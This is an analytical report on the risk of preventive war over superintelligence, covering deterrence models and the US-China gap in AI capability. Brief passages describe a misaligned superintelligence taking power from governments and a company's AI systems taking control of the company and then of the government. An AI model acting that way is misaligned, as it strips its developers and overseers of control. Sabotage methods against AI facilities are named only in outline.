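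Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks this into three claims that must all hold, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival: China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%), China does enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%), and the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%). Together, these give a probability of about 25%. His numbers also imply a chance of about 17% that China attacks and the United States does not back down, the path closest to war. That figure is rough because it treats the claims as independent, while Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response.

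The possible attacks range from hacking a training run to cutting a data centre's cables, killing researchers, firing missiles and, at the extreme, detonating nuclear weapons high above the United States to destroy its electronics. Cyberattacks are already routine between these governments, and a rival could carry out the mildest of them without admitting it. By contrast, attacking Osiraq required aircraft, and attacking Natanz required exceptional malware. Deniability also weakens deterrence, because a threat to retaliate works only if the victim can tell who attacked.

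Critics of MAIM ask what would trigger the sabotage. A nuclear test is a single event, but AI improves continuously, so the leading country could add computing power in small steps without ever giving its rival a clear reason to act. Delaney replies that vague limits can deter too. Russia doesn't know exactly what its aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot one down, and it would probably be more aggressive if it knew that none ever would. A rival could also show where its limits are by starting with mild attacks. These replies work only if both governments correctly interpret the signals, which in this case would be acts of sabotage.

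The most direct estimates of the risk of preventive war over AGI are low in absolute terms. Burdette and Demelash (2025) reach this conclusion in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* after studying three scenarios. According to the newsletter Import AI, the paper finds war most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring decisive advantages, rapid change and lasting gains for whoever gets there first. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, similarly thinks the actual rate of progress matters less for stability than what leaders believe about it.

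Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The earlier model may explain why. Once the leader is 64 times as capable, it has the most to lose from the follower's catching up. If progress levels off and the follower draws level, the leader's chance of winning falls from about 98% to 50%. The threshold for war is then about 21 points if each side would lose two years' worth of the prize by fighting. But a leader that far ahead may expect to lose very little, and if it would lose only half a year's worth, the threshold drops to about 13 points. A state that attacks while behind would usually expect much heavier losses.

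Attacks on AI facilities could also happen in wars fought for other reasons, as most attacks on nuclear facilities have. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its war with the United States. Delaney thinks Chinese strikes on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

### What nuclear weapons change

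If a war cost each side four years' worth of the prize instead of two, the follower could tolerate a one-year fall of about 44 points. That is more than the 41 it could lose, so no jump, however sudden, would make war unavoidable. A nuclear war would cost far more than four years' worth of the prize.

Fearon, in his essay for Kreps and colleagues, doubts that getting to AGI first would bring a sudden leap in military advantage. To escape nuclear retaliation, the leading state would need either a first strike that destroys nearly all of its rival's weapons or a near-perfect defence. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at the same time, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. The rival could add decoys, isolate its command systems from outside networks or hide bombs inside the leading state's territory. He compares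 the rival to North Korea, which has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy but is quite secure from invasion.

If he is right, a lead of 64 to 1 might give little leverage over a nuclear state's vital interests. The premise of MAIM would also fail, because a government that doesn't expect to lose its sovereignty has much less reason to sabotage a rival. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment makes a similar case in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, arguing that even a rival with a massive lead in AGI cannot fully impose its will on a state that can answer an attack with a devastating nuclear strike.

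Fearon's argument is strongest over the long run, because most of his countermeasures take time. He grants that shorter timelines could plausibly be more destabilising by causing panicked responses, and that in a severe crisis, better odds of a successful first strike could make each side fear that the other will strike. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, states would take high-risk steps to keep their ability to threaten a nuclear strike if AGI endangered it. The speed of takeoff therefore matters even if deterrence survives, because defenders have to adapt before a rival can exploit a temporary weakness. Nuclear weapons also offer little protection to the many countries that have none and lack a reliable nuclear-armed ally.

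### A jump too fast to stop

Preventive war takes time because a rival has to notice the jump in the leader's AI capabilities, understand what it means, choose a target and act. Delaney argues that if takeoff is too fast, the rival may not react until it is over. If it is too slow, the leader may never gain a decisive advantage, so nobody has to stop it. If it takes months to years, the rival probably has both a reason to attack and the time to do it. He thinks a surprise jump would break from the fairly steady progress so far, though a large algorithmic breakthrough could cause one.

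The risk of war would then be greatest at middling speeds and lower at slow and fast ones. The model produces the same pattern. Suppose the follower needs six months to respond and the leader gains its 64-fold advantage in one month. The follower's chance of winning is then 1.5%, and its expected payoff from fighting is negative, so it gives in without a war. But the leader can now take almost everything, so a government that feared domination as much as war would not be reassured by the lower risk of war at high speeds.

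Expecting such a jump could also move the danger earlier. If the follower knows that the leader might jump next year without warning, then in the model the follower does better by attacking now once the chance of a jump exceeds about 59%, even if the leader offers it the best terms it can while they wait. If each side would lose only one year's worth of the prize in a war, the threshold is about 33%. As with the hidden programmes that Debs and Monteiro describe, some attacks would then hit a leader that wasn't about to jump.

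These figures don't account for the possibility that a very fast takeoff goes wrong for the leader. A misaligned superintelligence, one that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, might take power from both governments. This risk gives the follower another reason to stop the leader. It also gives the leader a reason to stop, which no rising state in the earlier models had.

### Firms, governments and thieves

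Most leading AI developers are companies, and companies don't fight wars. Christiano told Kokotajlo that a major nation could plausibly pull ahead and eventually win a war handily, but he did not think this plausible for smaller entities such as corporations. Kokotajlo answered that a company could gain control of the American government without fighting it, through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery". He mostly imagines that the company's own AI systems have already taken control of the company. Theories of war between states are of little help in understanding this danger.

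Rival companies in the same country can also make enforceable promises to each other, which states can't. If one American developer agreed with another to share its safety research or limit its training runs, courts or regulators could penalize it for breaking its word. No court or regulator has comparable authority over both an American and a Chinese developer, so the commitment problem passes to their governments.

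A company's lead in AI gives its country an advantage only if the government can use it. Delaney treats the United States as a single actor but admits that private companies make many of the key decisions there, at least until the government steps in. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders may doubt Washington's ability to control AGI that a private laboratory has built. They might prefer to let the Americans go first, then steal or imitate the result and put it to better use. If that is their plan, sabotaging American research would slow the work they hope to copy.

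Software is also much easier to steal than steel mills or shipyards. Germany needed decades to build an economy as large as Britain's, but a thief who copies a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, has an equally good model the same day. Brundage cites RAND's finding that the leading companies are years away from defending themselves reliably against sophisticated state attackers. Theft could keep the follower close and so remove its reason to attack. But it could also let the follower catch up faster than any other method, and the leader would then quickly lose its advantage, which is the situation Burdette and Demelash consider more dangerous.

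Computing power limits how much a rival gains by stealing a model, because the rival still needs chips to run it. If the leader had 64 times the rival's capability and five times its chips, the theft would reduce the capability ratio to about 5, assuming capability is proportional to both model quality and the number of chips. Delaney makes this point about China, which has less computing power than the United States. Data centres are also large and hard to hide, so they are the part of an AI programme that a rival can most easily count or bomb.

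### Agreeing on the pace

Slowing progress for everyone would reduce the power shift while letting the leader stay ahead. If both sides went from monthly back to yearly doubling and the follower stayed six months behind, the ratio would eventually fall from 64 to 1.4. This is a version of Chadefaux's bargain, in which a rising state gives up some of its future strength. Kokotajlo, who now directs the AI Futures Project, and several co-authors have proposed something like it in "AI 2040", which he discussed on Lawfare's podcast. Their plan would delay superintelligence by having the United States and China make their AI research extremely transparent to each other.

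Transparency helps only if each government would rather hold back when it is sure the other is doing so. RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* models the choice of whether to accelerate as a game in which a government may prefer to race even then. Suppose, for illustration, that racing alone is worth 10 to a government, joint restraint 6, a race between both 4, and restraint while the other races 1. Each government then does better by racing whatever the other does, so seeing the other's research would not change its choice.

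Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that cumulative risks such as misuse or loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. In the illustration, suppose the risk of disaster from any race, by one side or both, lowers each government's expected payoff by 5. Racing alone is now worth 5, less than the 6 from joint restraint, so neither wants to race if it trusts the other to hold back. If one does race, the other still loses less by joining in (1) than by falling behind (4). Joint restraint and a race by both sides are now both stable, and verification can determine which one they reach. Transparency can therefore help prevent a race only if leaders believe in the shared danger.

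Verification would have to be quick as well as accurate. Suppose the leader stops and a follower six months behind secretly continues. The follower draws level after six months whether capability doubles yearly or monthly. After a year, it has 1.4 times the leader's capability with yearly doubling and 64 times with monthly doubling. A month's delay in detecting the cheating would let the follower's capability double in the fast case, but would hardly matter in the slow one.

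Brundage thinks inspectors could rely largely on counting computations. Each chip can perform a limited number per second, and a few companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could ask a country to account for most of its computing power. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, are less hopeful about traditional arms control because military and civilian AI are so similar that inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to set standards that make military systems recognisable. That might reassure governments about weapons, but it would not limit how quickly AI as a whole improves.

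RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy would make American AI harder to disrupt and prepare the country to counter its rivals' new military capabilities, without trying to slow any country's AI development. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay that applies Fearon's explanations for war to AI, warns that national pride may lead leaders to refuse to give up autonomy even when coordination requires it.

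The time needed for negotiation is another obstacle. Brundage points out that governments took years to research, negotiate and carry out earlier arms control agreements with serious verification. If capability doubled every month, systems would be about 17 million times as capable at the end of a two-year negotiation as at the start. Governments would probably have to agree on the pace of a fast takeoff before it started, when leaders have the least evidence that they need an agreement.

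## How large and lasting the gaps between AI developers have been

Whether rivals in AI face a sudden shift in power depends on how large a lead is and how long it lasts. Since early 2024, leads among American companies have been small or brief, and the best Chinese models have stayed about half a year behind the best American ones. Rivals matched the largest jumps within months. These comparisons all come from test scores, which are a poor guide to how much power a model gives its country.

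### Who has led, and for how long

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The highest score has risen at a steady rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Non-reasoning models improved by only about 6 points a year.

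According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, a new model has taken the record score 17 times since February 2024, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks. But companies often broke their own records, and in Epoch's scores up to June 2026, only nine of the 17 changes moved the record to a different company. OpenAI held it for about 94% of the time between September 2024 and June 2026, and Google held it twice, for 16 and 23 days.

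OpenAI led for a long time, but by a small margin. In February 2026 the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored 156.2, 155.0 and 154.6, a spread of about six weeks' progress. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the record in June, it beat OpenAI's best model by 0.8 points, less than the margin of error of about three points either way on each score.

The record was still contested in the autumn. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a new record of 166 in September. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that by late October Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, and Astra shared the top spot with Claude Opus 5.5. On a different index, Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

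Different companies also lead in different fields. Epoch's Jaeho Lee gave GPT-6 Astra a record score of 170 for mathematics but put it three points behind Fable 5.1 for software engineering (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Kan, Megalaa and colleagues rank its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first on 206 tasks from 11 fields but call it bad at software engineering (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026).

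Companies' own comparisons need more caution. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra led Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113.

### How far behind China is

US models have set every record on Epoch AI's index since 2023. Epoch calculates that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. That calculation covers models up to December 2025. The table uses Epoch's later scores to extend it to early August 2026, counting how long each US record stood before a Chinese model matched or beat it.

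| Chinese model | Released | American records it was the first to match | Months after each record |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | o1-mini | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2, 3.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | o3, o3-pro | 9.4, 7.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 8.0, 6.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex | 7.1, 5.3 |

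The ten delays average 6.5 months, the same figure that 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives. The first five and the last five also average 6.5 months each, so these scores show no sign that China was catching up. Individual delays are much less reliable than the average. Qwen3, for instance, matched Gemini 2.5 Pro by a margin of only 0.1 points.

News reports often give the gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage, and those figures have been shrinking. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% in June, down from 9% in May. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%.

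A percentage gap depends on where the scale starts. On Epoch's index, Kimi K3 was five points, or 3%, below Claude Fable 5 in July. If the scale started at GPT-4's score of 126, those five points would be a 14% gap. At a pace of 14 points a year, they are more than four months of progress. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found a similar discrepancy on the index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models. China's GLM-5.2 matched an American model released 3.4 months earlier, yet its score of 51 was 15% below the leader's 60.

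Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anybody can download and run them. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months, or 8 points, since January. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months, or 7 points.

Open-weight models have a shorter estimated lag than China, even though most of them are Chinese. The estimates cover different periods, and the lag also depends on how it is measured. Kimi K3's lag, for example, is 5.3 months if measured from the last American record it beat and 4.4 months if measured from the first one it failed to beat.

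The lag also varies by skill. Open-weight models trail by about seven months on Epoch AI's test of understanding photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, according to Epoch's *Open-weight models*.

### Why the lag has held steady

Chinese AI developers have stayed close to American ones with far less computing power. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an essay in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Based on past trends, that alone should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP thinks Chinese laboratories make up about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

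The essay uses the word "drafting" instead, as when a cyclist rides in another's slipstream. Chinese developers also adopt efficiency methods that American laboratories have already proved, and they can buy specialised training data months later at much lower prices. Kokotajlo similarly describes a wind that pushes both cars, though most of this wind comes from the car in front.

If this is right, a steady lag doesn't mean that the follower is on its way to overtaking the leader. A developer that keeps up by relying on the leader's advances can't pass the leader that way, and it slows down when the leader does. Organski's challenger, by contrast, grows through its own population, industry and government, and would keep growing if the dominant state stopped.

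American companies have started hiding their models' full reasoning to make it harder for rivals to train on the outputs, a practice called distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this and other measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, and OpenAI says its testers' success at extracting hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the measures, and Chinese resellers already offer access to Claude through foreign proxies. Hiding the reasoning is also less effective for programming tasks, because outsiders can still see which files a model edits and which tests it runs.

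Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that export controls and the crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. ChinaTalk estimates a gap of 13 to 14 months if drafting stopped entirely. The gap would open gradually, since Chinese laboratories would keep what they had already learned. But a decision in the United States would cause it, and Chinese leaders who saw it coming might have the same reason to act early that a declining state has.

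### Jumps, and how soon rivals matched them

The largest jump on Epoch's index came with the first reasoning models. The top score rose from 130 in June 2024 to 142.7 that December, a gain that would have taken about two years at the older models' pace. OpenAI made the whole jump in two steps. China's DeepSeek was the first other company to pass the first step, about four months later, and Google passed the second after three and a half months. So a jump worth about two years of progress gave OpenAI the top score for about six and a half months.

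In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains in hacking ability that the UK's AI Security Institute has seen since it began testing in 2023, according to its July paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The two American companies improved in the same month, so neither gained much on the other, but both moved further ahead of other developers.

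In AISI's tests, China's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, performed about as well as closed models four months older on 70 short hacking tasks, and about as well as a model nearly seven months older on simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. In 2025, open-weight models lagged closed ones by 6 to 10 months. The models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before the April jump, and AISI warns that the result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat it.

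Later evidence suggests that they hadn't repeated it quickly. UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3 in July and found it significantly below the newest American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder reports that it couldn't manage the hardest levels of a test built from 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. In October, Mantell and Stewart estimated that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity.

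A lag of that length means a larger gap in ability than AISI's earlier estimates implied. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of the hacking tasks the best models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, a model four to seven months behind the leader can handle tasks about a third to a half as long. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of eight months, at which the same model could handle tasks 55% to 70% as long.

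The record may have jumped again in November. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, gives the current record as 174. That would be 8 points above the September record, a gain that would ordinarily take nearly seven months, made in about three. Some of the gain may come from rescoring, though. Epoch's figure for Fable 5.1 rose from 164 to 166 between September and October though the model hadn't changed, and Globaia's score for GPT-4 is four points below Epoch's.

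Scores on single tests jump far more than averages do. On a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and its predecessor 27.6%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. An index made of dozens of tests could rise steadily while one ability improves suddenly, so a government worried about one dangerous skill should watch the test for that skill.

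### Leads that outsiders can't see

Epoch dates models by their public release, but a developer can use a model internally before releasing it. A ChinaTalk article suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. It therefore adds about two months to the American lead, which would make the Chinese lag about eight and a half months instead of six and a half. The two months are one writer's estimate, and outsiders can't check it.

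Companies also release some abilities only to selected customers. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards and is for the public, while Mythos is for organisations that apply for access.

Longer delays before release could make a steady gap look as if it were suddenly closing. If American laboratories held every model back for six more months of safety tests, the public gap would shrink from 6.5 months to almost nothing, although their best models would be no less advanced. Chinese developers would also have fewer new models to learn from, and ChinaTalk predicts that the true gap would hold or even widen. An American leader who relied on public scores could wrongly think China was about to catch up. A Chinese leader has to guess what American laboratories are hiding, like the declining state that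 suspects a secret weapons programme in Debs and Monteiro's argument.

Hidden models matter most if they speed up research on the next ones, because a developer could then use its lead to extend it. The evidence that this has happened on a large scale is mixed. Epoch AI found that the pace of progress on its index nearly doubled around April 2024, from about 8 to about 15 points a year, but linked this to reasoning models and new training methods rather than to AI doing research. The pace has been steady since then. AI may still be helping if ideas are also getting harder to find, but a strong feedback loop should make progress accelerate. The score of 174, if it holds up, might be the start of such an acceleration, but one score is too little to tell.

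Tests on real work suggest a modest effect so far. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The best two scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that these two newer models top Epoch's index but also fell short of its standard for an employee.

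Eleven tasks is a small sample, however, and Epoch's staff write reports, whereas research at an AI laboratory is mostly software work. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 built a working prototype of an operating system in eight days by coordinating more than 1,000 copies of itself. This is the company's own demonstration, but the work is closer to what AI researchers do than Epoch's tasks are. A model can also save employees a great deal of time even if its work falls short of their standard.

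### From benchmark scores to power

A lead on a benchmark gives a country power only if its people use the better model, and many have little reason to when a model six months behind does their work well enough. *La IA china acorta distancias* (El Financiero, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven models to build an online coffee shop, and most of the sites worked perfectly. Claude Fable 5 cost $48.99, Kimi K3 $11.91 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max $4.08. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have adopted Chinese models, which they run on local servers. One San Francisco start-up cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by switching to a model from Shanghai, though its founder says he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem.

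A lead in AI models helps much more in fields where the hardest tasks decide the outcome, such as chip design or finding software flaws. Much of the economy therefore gains little from such a lead, but a few fields that matter for military power might gain a lot.

Access to chips can make the gap in power larger than the gap in model scores, because a rival needs chips to run its models, whether it built them or stole them. American laboratories could run about 16 times as many copies of an equally good model. Cheaper models offset part of this advantage. At advertised prices, one of AISI's simulated network attacks cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far. Revenue also matters because it pays for the next generation of chips, and China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic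 do.

Armed forces add the longest delay, because they have to buy a system, test it, train people to use it and change how they fight. If the United States and China both took three years to do this, the United States would keep its lead of about seven months. But if the United States took three years and China two, China would field each new ability about five months earlier. China would field new abilities first whenever its armed forces absorbed them more than about seven months faster than the American forces did. Nobody measures this difference in speed as carefully as they measure benchmark scores.

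Hacking is the area where a high test score can most directly lead to real harm, because the weapon is software and doesn't need to be manufactured. But AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success on them overstates what a model could do against a well-protected target. Defenders can use the models too. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing, and once Firefox's developers fix a flaw, a rival's model can't exploit it six months later.
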